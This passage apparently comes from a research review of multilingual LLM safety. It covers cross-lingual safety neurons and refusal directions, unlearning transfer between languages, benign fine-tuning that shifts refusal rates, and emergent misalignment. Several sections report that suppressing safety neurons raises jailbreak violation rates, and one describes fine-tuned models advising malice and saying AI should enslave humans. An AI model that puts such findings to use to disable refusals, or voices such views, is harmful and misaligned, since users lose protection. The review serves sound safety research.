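Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens. For each language, they took the neurons that most affected the model's output on harmful prompts, discarded those that also mattered for ordinary prompts, and called the rest safety neurons. They counted a safety neuron as shared if it was on both the English list and the other language's list. Shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total.

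In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for neurons that responded more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They did this separately for English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The neurons selected in all six languages made up 0.12% of those examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

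Both teams suppressed the neurons and measured the violation rate on MultiJail. The averages before and after were, in per cent:

| Neurons suppressed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all safety neurons | 19.9 to 52.4 | 31.5 to 67.5 |
| Attention, shared with English | 22.1 to 34.0 | 35.1 to 40.7 |
| Feed-forward, all safety neurons | 16.4 to 76.8 | 26.5 to 76.4 |
| Feed-forward, shared by six languages | 16.4 to 69.1 | 26.5 to 71.6 |

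The starting rates differ partly because the averages cover different languages. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than three points in every case.

Suppressing the shared attention neurons had about a third of the effect of suppressing all the safety neurons in Qwen and a sixth in Llama, although Zhang and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. Most of the effect therefore came from neurons outside the overlap with English, or from suppressing both groups together. In the feed-forward layers, by contrast, suppressing the neurons common to six languages produced about 90% of the full effect. This is much better evidence for a compact shared mechanism, but Xie and colleagues chose these neurons for their response to harmful prompts. Suppressing them may stop the model from detecting harm, which would prevent refusals even if the refusal mechanism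 itself were intact.

The two sets lie in different kinds of layer, so no neuron can belong to both. Refusals evidently depend on shared components in more than one place, which again fits the finding that an attack can work around frozen weights.

Both teams also tried to improve refusals by training only a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained the English safety neurons, which include all the shared ones, on refusals in English and several other languages, changing less than 0.6% of the weights. Llama's average violation rate on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 13.1%. The effect extended to languages outside the training data. When they left Bengali out, violation rates in Bengali on two sets of prompts still fell from 66% and 73% to between 13% and 15%.

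Training the same neurons on English refusals alone gave inconsistent results. The average rate on MultiJail fell to 11.0% in Llama, rose slightly in Qwen3, and more than doubled in Gemma, from 10.9% to 23.5%. This partly supports the threshold account. Under that account, strengthening refusals in English should do little for languages that activate the mechanism weakly, while translated examples would help by connecting those languages to it. But the account gives no reason to expect English safety training to make a model less safe.

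Xie and colleagues restricted LoRA updates to the outputs of their neurons shared across six languages. In five languages not used to find those neurons, the average violation rate fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3. But on the main evaluation, an equally small set of English safety neurons worked almost as well, with a violation rate of 6.8% in Llama compared with 5.3% for the shared set.

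Xie and colleagues tested the shared mechanism more directly, without any training. They averaged the shared neurons' activations while a model was refusing in English and Chinese, then added that average while the model answered prompts in other languages. Violation rates fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma. The pattern from English and Chinese refusals therefore carries over to other languages, but it restores only some of the missing refusals.

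### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

A model could recognise that a Hindi prompt is harmful and still answer it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. They tested the model in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

To measure detection, they computed one direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they computed a second from the difference between cases where the model refused and cases where it complied. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

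In the middle layers, the detection directions were very similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. The signal was at least 1.5 times as large in English as in any of the other languages. The detection and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The change that accompanied refusal was largest near the end of the network.

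Adding the detection direction while the model wrote its answer made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (margin of error 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful prompts. This supports the idea that refusal can work in these languages once the signal of harm is strong enough.

The languages had less in common in the late layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most with harmful prompts. In the middle of the network, English shared between five and seven of its ten with each Indian language. At the last layer it shared at most two, about as many as expected by chance. The mechanism that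 turns detection into a refusal may therefore be partly separate for each language, but Kompella and Mahajan did not change the routing to test whether it causes the difference in refusals.

Their distinction between detecting harm and refusing affects how to interpret the universal refusal direction. Wang and colleagues calculated this direction from harmful and harmless prompts, much as Kompella and Mahajan did for detection, so the 14 languages may mainly share the recognition of harm. But Wang and colleagues included only those harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, so their direction probably reflects both detection and refusal. They acknowledge that a model has to identify harm before it refuses.

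It also leads to a different prediction about harmful fine-tuning. If English training changed only the late experts that English uses, refusals in Hindi should survive. Poppi and colleagues found that refusals in Hindi did not survive, but neither of their models was a mixture-of-experts model. Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in the late layers of a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. This model does not write out its reasoning before answering, so they could not use it to check their results on how a refusal develops during an answer.

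### When safety and language are hard to separate

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found that strengthening refusal affects the language in which some models write, but not others. If languages share a refusal mechanism, one might expect no such effect. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At each layer they chose the five features that best predicted harmful answers, the five that best predicted safe ones and the five that best identified the language of the prompt.

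In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features for harmful answers and those for language pointed in partly similar directions, with average cosines of 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma the cosines were only about 0.1. Suppressing the harm features on Hindi prompts reduced harmful answers in all three models, but because of this overlap, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma's language hardly changed.

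Another experiment replaced the Vietnamese features for harmful answers with the Chinese ones and suppressed the Vietnamese features for safe answers. In Qwen, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features were most alike, the share of output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, which is severe language confusion. It fell by 5 points in Gemma and by less than one in Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the overlap between safety and language features predicts such side effects. The order of the results fits this conclusion, but the evidence comes from a few interventions, each at a single layer.

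Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that English shared the fewest safety features with other languages, which is harder to reconcile with a universal refusal direction. In Qwen's late layers, English's similarity to any other language never exceeded 0.25, while the similarity between Arabic and Russian reached 0.68. Yet Wang and colleagues had found that the English refusal direction worked across languages in the same three models. Both results can be true because a direction can combine small contributions from many features, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only five at a time. Their features also predict whether the model gives a harmful answer, whereas the refusal direction distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

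The paper's measurements and discussion conflict on which features are more tied to language. In Llama and Qwen, the measurements show the features for harmful answers becoming more tied to language towards the output, but according to the discussion, the features for safe answers are more tied to it. If the discussion is right, developers repairing weak refusals may be able to improve the detection of harm in many languages at once but still have to teach the model to refuse in each one.

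## Measuring how much forgetting crosses languages (late 2025 to January 2026)

Unlearning, like interventions on refusals, can change the language in which a model writes. A test may then count a correct answer in the wrong language as forgetting, a problem one team described in October 2025. In January 2026, two larger studies measured how much forgetting transferred between many pairs of languages and concluded that most standard methods leave the facts accessible in other languages. They measured more transfer than that conclusion suggests, and the amount depends heavily on the unlearning method and how forgetting is tested.

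### Correct answers in the wrong language

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as a birthday, a job and a hobby. They wrote a question and answer about every attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, 1,400 pairs in all. They trained Llama 2, whose pretraining was mostly English, and the multilingual Qwen2-7B on all the pairs until both models gave the answers almost perfectly. They then made the models unlearn some of the people in English only, using either gradient ascent or gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent.

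Their first measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. After unlearning in English, Qwen2 scored 0.64 out of 1 in Chinese and 0 in the other four languages on the people it was meant to forget. It also scored almost nothing in those four languages on the people it was meant to remember, so the zeros alone don't show that unlearning removed the facts.

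Qwen2 was answering in Chinese. When asked in Russian what fun activity Susan Ashley enjoys, it replied that this person loves kayaking. The answer was correct, but it shared no words with the Russian reference answer, so it was counted as forgotten.

To measure this language confusion, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into overlapping fragments of a fixed length $n$ and ran a language detector on every fragment. Their N-Mix score is the percentage in the wrong language:

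$$\text{N-Mix}_n = 100 \times \frac{\text{fragments not in the language of the question}}{\text{all fragments}}$$

They averaged the score over fragment lengths of 3 to 6. An answer that starts in Russian and switches to Chinese halfway would score about 50. After English unlearning, Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions and 96 on Korean ones, while Llama 2 stayed below 1 in every language. Llama 3.1, which they tested on a different set of languages, answered English questions in Spanish (99) but mostly answered German questions in German (9).

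To measure how much the models had forgotten, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each answer contained the right information, whatever its language. By this measure, Qwen2 still answered 50% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 92% of the retain-set questions. The unlearning had therefore worked only partially, and much less well than the ROUGE-L scores suggested.

Without a retain-only oracle, it is hard to tell how much of that 50% is residual access. Some attributes have only two or three possible values, and random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The test was also very small, since all the forget-set scores are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 questions per language, seven about each of two people.

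Hwang and colleagues propose that the switch happens because a model that represents English and Chinese similarly can make the English answer less likely by giving the same answer in Chinese. In support, Qwen2 did not switch languages when they had taught it the facts only in English. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why Qwen2 answered Russian questions in Chinese when the training had not penalised any Russian answers. It also doesn't explain why the model gave Chinese answers about the people it was supposed to remember, even when gradient difference was training it to answer those questions in English.

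The researchers recommend judging answers by meaning and unlearning facts in every language in which the model learned them. Unlearning in all these languages cut the average N-Mix score from 79 to 0.4 in Qwen2 and from 22 to 0.5 in Llama 3.1. The researchers did not report how many facts survived this. A developer would need to know which languages the model learned the facts in, a difficulty that also applies to Lu and Koehn's mixture.

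Language confusion makes forgetting look more widespread than it is, so it can't explain why earlier studies found little transfer. But it casts doubt on any report of broad transfer that relies on exact wording. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, found that after NPO, some facts that had become inaccessible in one language were still available in another. This was true for each of the eight languages it examined.

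### Ninety pairs of languages

*Multilingual Amnesia* measures transfer in the most detail of any paper from this period. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, translated TOFU from English into French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, and taught Aya-Expanse-8B the whole benchmark in all ten languages. They then made separate copies of the model unlearn two of the benchmark's 200 authors, each in a single language, and tested every copy in all ten. They also trained a retain-only oracle, a model that learned only the other 198 authors.

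They used three methods: gradient difference, gradient difference with an extra term that penalises drift from the original model (the KL variant), and NPO. Their main measure was the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$ to question $q$. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6. Without the adjustment, long answers would look forgotten merely because they are long. After unlearning in English, the probabilities for forget-set answers were:

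| Test language | Before | Retain-only oracle | Gradient difference | KL variant | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

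The Mila team concludes that forgetting is mostly confined to the language of unlearning. This fits NPO fairly well but the other two methods less so. Averaged over all 90 pairs of different languages, the probability was 0.94 before unlearning and 0.12 in the oracle, a gap of about 0.82. Gradient difference lowered it to 0.60, closing 41% of the gap. The KL variant closed 61% and NPO only 10%.

The paper also claims that the size of the transfer is consistent across methods, because the results for the 90 pairs correlate strongly from one method to another. But results that follow the same pattern across pairs can correlate strongly even when their sizes differ. If one method had exactly half the effect of another on every pair, their results would still correlate perfectly.

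The probability measure has the same weakness as word overlap, because a model that answers correctly in another language gives the expected answer a lower probability. After unlearning with gradient difference in Indonesian, for example, the model tended to answer Indonesian questions in English. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be language confusion, in which case even less forgetting crossed languages than was measured.

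Transfer also differed by direction. With the KL variant, unlearning in English left Russian answers at 38% of their original probability, whereas unlearning in Russian left English answers at 20%. The paper suggests that unlearning in a language with fewer resources may affect English more than the reverse, but on average this holds only for the KL variant. With the other two methods, unlearning in English affected the other languages slightly more than unlearning in those languages affected English. The paper also describes the effect of Arabic unlearning on Farsi as marginal, but its table shows the probability falling from 0.91 to 0.41.

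Retained facts were damaged most where forgetting spread furthest. Under the KL variant, unlearning two authors in Russian reduced the probability of correct Russian answers about the other authors from 0.93 to 0.53. NPO barely affected retained facts in any language. The forgetting that spread across languages was still partly specific to the targeted facts. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the probability of correct French answers fell by 0.72 for the forget set but only by 0.10 for the retain set.

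The researchers also ran a separate experiment on stereotypes, using multiple-choice questions about nationalities. When they trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped nationality, it chose fewer stereotyped answers in all the languages. Changes in how a model tends to reply, such as whether it complies with harmful requests, may cross languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact. The comparison is loose, because the training differed and the model was more biased in some languages to begin with.

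### How well linguistic distance predicts transfer

The Mila team then asked whether forgetting crosses more easily between similar languages. They compared distances from URIEL, a database of linguistic features, with how much of the original probability remained in each of the 90 pairs. Syntactic distance, which reflects features such as word order, had the strongest correlation, with $r$ between 0.347 and 0.399 depending on the method. Distances based on the languages' sounds had weaker correlations, from 0.123 to 0.300.

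A correlation of this size explains little. The square of $r$ is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for:

$$0.347^2 \approx 0.12, \qquad 0.399^2 \approx 0.16$$

So syntactic distance accounts for 12 to 16% of the variation in survival rate between pairs. A developer who predicted each pair's survival rate from its syntactic distance, instead of using the overall average, would reduce the typical error by only 6 to 8%.

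Predictions based on language distance can be badly wrong. Korean is unrelated to English and has a very different word order, yet after English unlearning with gradient difference its probability fell to 0.30, lower than Russian's 0.45. A distance that is the same in both directions also can't explain why English-to-Russian transfer differs from Russian-to-English transfer.

The paper reports very small p-values for the syntactic correlation, between 0.0001 and 0.0008, which match what one would get by treating the 90 language pairs as independent observations. The pairs aren't independent, because the experiment has only ten languages and each appears in 18 pairs. If Hindi is unusual for some reason other than syntax, that affects all 18 of its pairs. The relationship may be real, and Xiang and colleagues later found the strongest transfer between languages that share a script and a family.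 But it is too weak for a developer to use it to decide which languages can be left untested.

### Removing a subspace from the weights

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried a different kind of method. They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. Their models included Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, an earlier relative of Aya-Expanse. Their forget set covered 20 authors, ten times as many as in *Multilingual Amnesia*.

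Their own method, UNLEARN, looks for the part of the weights that stores the unwanted facts and removes it. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Train the model on the forget set and record how the weights change. A few directions in weight space usually capture most of that change, and together they form the forget subspace.
2. Do the same for unrelated tasks that the model should still perform.
3. Remove from the forget subspace whatever overlaps with those other tasks.
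4. Delete the part of the weights that lies in the remaining subspace.

If $Q$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the last step amounts to a projection:

$$w' = w - QQ^{\top}w$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, $w = (3, 4)$, with a forget direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another task along $(1, 0)$. Deleting the whole forget direction would also change the first weight, which the other task depends on. Subtracting the forget direction's overlap with the other task leaves $(0, 0.8)$, or $(0, 1)$ as a unit vector. Removing the part of $w$ along that vector gives $w' = (3, 0)$, which leaves the other task's weight unchanged. This resembles removing a refusal direction, except that it changes the weights instead of the activations.

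Lizzo and Heck compared UNLEARN with six standard methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and preference training. They used TOFU's two scores, utility and forget quality. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do. Forget quality is a p-value from a statistical test that compares two models' outputs on the forget set. A small p-value means the outputs clearly differ, and values above 0.1 count as success. Lizzo and Heck describe this as a comparison with the original model, but the original fails the test with p-values below $10^{-12}$, so the comparison must be with a retain-only oracle, as in TOFU.

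From English to Spanish and from Spanish to English, all six standard methods failed the test in all three models, while UNLEARN passed with p-values between 0.16 and 0.25. But failing doesn't mean the model still knew the facts. Gradient ascent reduced utility to zero, and a model with no utility left differs from the oracle as clearly as one that has forgotten nothing. Gradient difference in English mostly destroyed Llama 3's Spanish performance, leaving it with a utility of 0.05 in Spanish and 0.59 in English.

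The size of the forget set also affects the test result, because more questions make a difference easier to detect. Before any unlearning, Llama 3's English p-value was 0.001 with two authors in the forget set and about $10^{-21}$ with 20. Within English, NPO passed easily with two or ten authors and failed only with 20. Lizzo and Heck chose the largest set as the hardest case, but it is harder partly because the test is more sensitive.

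When UNLEARN removed the facts in English from Aya-23, the results were:

| Test language | Utility before | Utility after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| Italian | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.263 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.248 |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.149 |
| Hindi, usual script | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| Chinese, Latin alphabet | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.153 |
| Chinese, usual script | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.046 |

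UNLEARN passed in Italian and Spanish but failed in Hindi and Chinese unless they were written in the Latin alphabet. This suggests that script affects transfer, although in Llama 4 the two forms of Hindi had nearly the same p-value (0.085 and 0.095). Unlearning in Hindi or Chinese in their usual scripts did not carry over to English, Spanish or Italian. The paper's abstract claims minimal degradation, which is reasonable for English, where utility fell by 8%, but less so for Spanish, where it fell by 19%, or for Chinese characters, where it fell by almost half.

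Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in every language except one and tested the one they had left out. This often worked better than unlearning in any single other language, though they report that it always did. In Llama 4, the Spanish p-value rose to 0.42, compared with 0.20 after unlearning in English alone. But in Aya-23 it was 0.165, lower than the 0.248 from English alone. Once a model passes the test, a higher p-value doesn't measure how much more it has forgotten.

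The most interesting experiment splits the forget subspace into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each language. Deleting the shared part made the model pass the test in every language with good utility. Deleting one language's remainder caused forgetting in that language and left the others almost unchanged. If this holds up, it explains how ordinary unlearning can affect only one language, because training can lower the score in that language by changing only its remainder. It would also be more direct evidence for a shared store of facts than the earlier work on single nouns. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach but selects layers instead of directions, and reports erasure in up to 12 languages after unlearning in three.

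These results need independent replication. Lizzo and Heck evaluated their own method, and some of their figures look wrong. After gradient difference in Spanish, Mixtral and Aya-23 have the same utility scores to four decimal places, 0.0439 in English and 0.4914 in Spanish, although the models are very different. The paper also gives two different p-values, 0.241 and 0.177, for UNLEARN's transfer from English to Spanish in Mixtral.

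### Why the amount of transfer varies so much

A larger experiment from September 2026 found that forgetting spread widely. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about recent events in ten languages, then tried six unlearning methods in one language at a time. They paired each fact to forget with a similar one to keep. For instance, a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton.

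On the facts the model was trained to forget, the average ROUGE-L score in the other nine languages fell from 0.77 to between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. Shao and colleagues call the transfer incomplete because scores were even lower in the language of unlearning. But their oracle, a model trained only on the data to be retained, scored 0.21, so on average there was no remaining access to the facts to detect. Transfer varied greatly between language pairs. After unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali, the model still scored 0.52 in English, while after the same training in English it scored 0.01 in Bengali.

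Damage from unlearning explains the low ROUGE-L scores better than language confusion does. NPO lowered the score on neighbouring facts only from 0.76 to 0.74 in the language of unlearning, but to 0.39 in the other languages. Language confusion could also produce low ROUGE-L scores, but it probably isn't the main cause here, because the answers also scored below the oracle's when the researchers used a multilingual model to compare them by meaning.

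The four designs compare as follows:

| | Models | Learning languages | Measure | Transfer with standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Qwen2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | Five | Word overlap, then a judge of meaning | Partial |
| *Multilingual Amnesia* | Aya-Expanse | Ten | Probability of the correct answer | 10 to 61% of the gap to the oracle |
| Lizzo and Heck | Several, from Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Apparently all the test languages | Statistical test against the oracle | No pass between English and Spanish |
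| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Ten | Word overlap, exact match and meaning | Scores below the oracle's on average |

The researchers agree that forgetting transfers unevenly between languages and that a test in one language is a poor guide to results in the others, but they disagree about which direction it transfers better. Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting usually spreads better from English than towards it, as in Shao's Bengali example, while the Mila team emphasised cases where the opposite was true.

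All of these experiments appear to have taught the model the same facts separately in each language, which makes forgetting most likely to stay within the language where the facts were unlearned. Forgetting may spread further when a model learned a fact from a single language, as it did with the falsehoods that Lu and Koehn taught only in English.

The strength of the unlearning might explain why *Multilingual Amnesia* and Shao's results differ, since both teams taught in parallel. In the Mila experiment, NPO stopped early, leaving an English probability of 0.25 compared with the oracle's 0.09, and little changed in other languages. In Shao's, NPO lowered the score in the unlearning language to 0.08, well below the oracle's 0.21, and both forgetting and damage spread to other languages. The models and measures also differed, so this is only a likely explanation. One could test it by stopping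 every run when the model matches the oracle in the unlearning language, then comparing how much knowledge remains in the others.

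## Ordinary fine-tuning shifts safety differently in each language (2026)

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to comply with harmful requests, and the damage reaches most languages. Developers usually fine-tune for other reasons, such as answering customers in Portuguese, and any change in what the model refuses is a side effect. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that, in English, training on ordinary instructions made two models more willing to answer harmful requests. In a much larger experiment in 2026, the same examples could make a model comply with more harmful requests, fewer, or about as many, depending on the languages used for training and testing.

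### The same thousand examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues started with 1,000 English examples generated by Gemini, each an instruction with a good reply. They checked by hand that none touched on safety, then had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Every version has the same content, so differences between models fine-tuned on different versions should come from the language, apart from translation errors and chance.

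The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune six small open models: Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion weights, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each model in each language with three random seeds. For each seed, they did one run with a single pass through the data and another with three passes, which produced 324 fine-tuned models in all. The six original models and 27 models trained with a different setting bring the total to 357.

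The researchers measured refusals with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts on 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed every translated prompt and rewrote the inaccurate ones. An automatic judge labelled the answers after they were translated into English. Each fine-tuned model was tested only in English and in its training language, so the experiment shows how training in Hindi affects refusals in Hindi and English, but it didn't test the effect on refusals in Danish.

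The paper gives exact figures for three models and three training languages. Compliance rates before and after one pass through the data were, in per cent:

| Model | Training language | English prompts | Prompts in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 to 65.5 | (the same) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 to 72.0 | 17.7 to 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 to 76.8 | 16.6 to 42.0 |
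| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 to 38.4 | (the same) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 to 49.5 | 13.2 to 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 to 50.5 | 23.0 to 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 to 69.8 | (the same) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 to 72.5 | 65.7 to 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 to 36.5 | 42.3 to 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on harmless Hindi examples weakened Gemma-3-1B's English refusals more than fine-tuning on the same examples in English did. After Hindi fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant in English but less compliant in Hindi, so testing in only one language would have misled a developer about the other.

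Qwen3-0.6B refused few English prompts before training, and its compliance fell afterward in every language except Chinese. This may not be an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect its general quality was collapsing. Its 4.8% compliance rate in Hindi could mean that it no longer wrote usable Hindi.

The larger models mostly changed less. Gemma-3-4B barely changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Training in other languages generally made it refuse English prompts more often, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase in Portuguese. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever the training language. Its compliance in the training language rose only when that language was English, Hindi,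 Portuguese or Spanish.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effect seen with English training. They divide each compliance rate after training by the rate before. In two-thirds of cases, this ratio was higher in the training language than it was for training and testing in English. But ratios exaggerate changes from a low starting point. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in English, yet the rise was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English.

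### What might explain the differences

One possibility is that the training was too strong. In practice, LoRA multiplies its correction by a scaling factor:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The main experiments used a factor of 8, which Hawkins and colleagues chose so that the models would adapt quickly to limited data. With a factor of 2, Gemma-3-1B's compliance on English prompts rose from 30.2% to 44.1% after English training, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. The weaker setting therefore reduced the damage without eliminating it.

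It also changed the order of the languages. Hindi training was now only slightly worse than English training, and Portuguese training was the mildest. But under both settings, training Llama-3.2-1B in Portuguese or Hindi weakened its English refusals more than training it in English did. The results are stronger evidence that languages differ than that any one language is the riskiest.

Changes in general ability don't explain the pattern either. As compliance with harmful requests rose, scores on a short test of academic subjects tended to rise in Gemma-3-1B but fell in Llama-3.2-1B. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmless requests hardly changed, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

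Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether the change depended on how much text is available in each language. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more text (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The other ten correlations, including all six for English prompts, were not statistically significant.

With only nine languages, one outlier can strongly affect such a correlation, and Irish is an obvious candidate. It has the least text of the nine and also had the worst training data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated set and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate and another 26% partly accurate. No other language had more than 2% inaccurate. When the models' answers were translated back into English, only 74% of the translations from Irish and 74% of those from Tagalog were accurate, compared with at least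 91% for each other language. A weak effect in Irish may therefore reflect poor data or poor measurement.

### Small internal shifts and large changes in behaviour

To see what fine-tuning had changed internally, Hawkins and colleagues computed a safety direction for each model in much the same way as a refusal direction, using 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts and a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. If $v_{\text{before}}$ and $v_{\text{after}}$ are the directions before and after fine-tuning, the drift is

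$$\Delta v = v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}$$

They reduced these drifts to two dimensions that captured most of the variation and measured the distance each model had moved.

In four of the six models, the versions that had moved less behaved more differently from the original. Among the Llama models, the versions that had moved least showed the largest rises in compliance. Among versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, those that had moved least refused more often than the original. The two smallest models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed no consistent relationship between movement and behavior.

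English training produced the largest drift in five of the six models, although the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. The paper's interpretation is that training in other languages moves a model a short way into a region where it is uncertain, where some models tend to refuse and others tend to comply. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why model families differ.

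A simpler explanation is that distance measures how far the safety direction moved but not which way. Suppose a model's safety direction is (0, 5) and its refusals depend only on the second number. Training that changes the direction to (4, 5) causes a drift of 4 without affecting refusals. Training that changes it to (0, 3) causes a drift of only 2 but weakens the signal for refusing. English training may change how a model represents English prompts in many ways unrelated to refusal. The English-trained models could also account for much of the correlation by themselves, since their safety directions moved far but their behavior changed little.

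### Whether this contradicts the language-agnostic account

The results for harmless data qualify but don't refute Poppi and colleagues' claim that safety information is language-agnostic. Harmful examples in any language train the model to comply with harmful requests, so they should all push a shared refusal mechanism in the same direction. Ordinary examples don't push it in a consistent direction. Their effect on refusals depends on which weights happen to change, and those may differ between Hindi and Portuguese text even if both languages use the same refusal mechanism.

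A shared mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee the same outcome in every language. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, changed in opposite directions in English and Hindi. The threshold account is consistent with this if training changes both the mechanism and how strongly prompts in one language activate it. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this, because they computed the safety direction only from English prompts.

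Larger models may also respond differently. In a more limited check, Hawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights in English and Hindi, using the weaker setting. The broad pattern was similar, with compliance falling in the Qwen models and rising in Llama on English prompts. But English training affected Llama's English refusals more than Hindi training did, whereas Hindi training had the larger effect in the 1-billion-weight model.

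### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a narrow harmful task, writing insecure code. The models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or claiming that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

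*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests whether such misbehaviour spreads from one language to others. After fine-tuning on insecure text in English, Tiny Aya models with 3.35 billion weights misbehaved in all eight test languages: English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The effect was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with what appears to be a shared misalignment direction.

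This evidence is preliminary. The abstract gives no rates, so the effect in Yoruba could be nearly as large as in English or barely detectable. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) reported in July that the team had submitted the work to a major conference and would make it public soon. The correlation with overlap could also arise because the model writes more competently in languages it represents more like English. In a language it handles badly, its answers may be too incoherent to count as misaligned.

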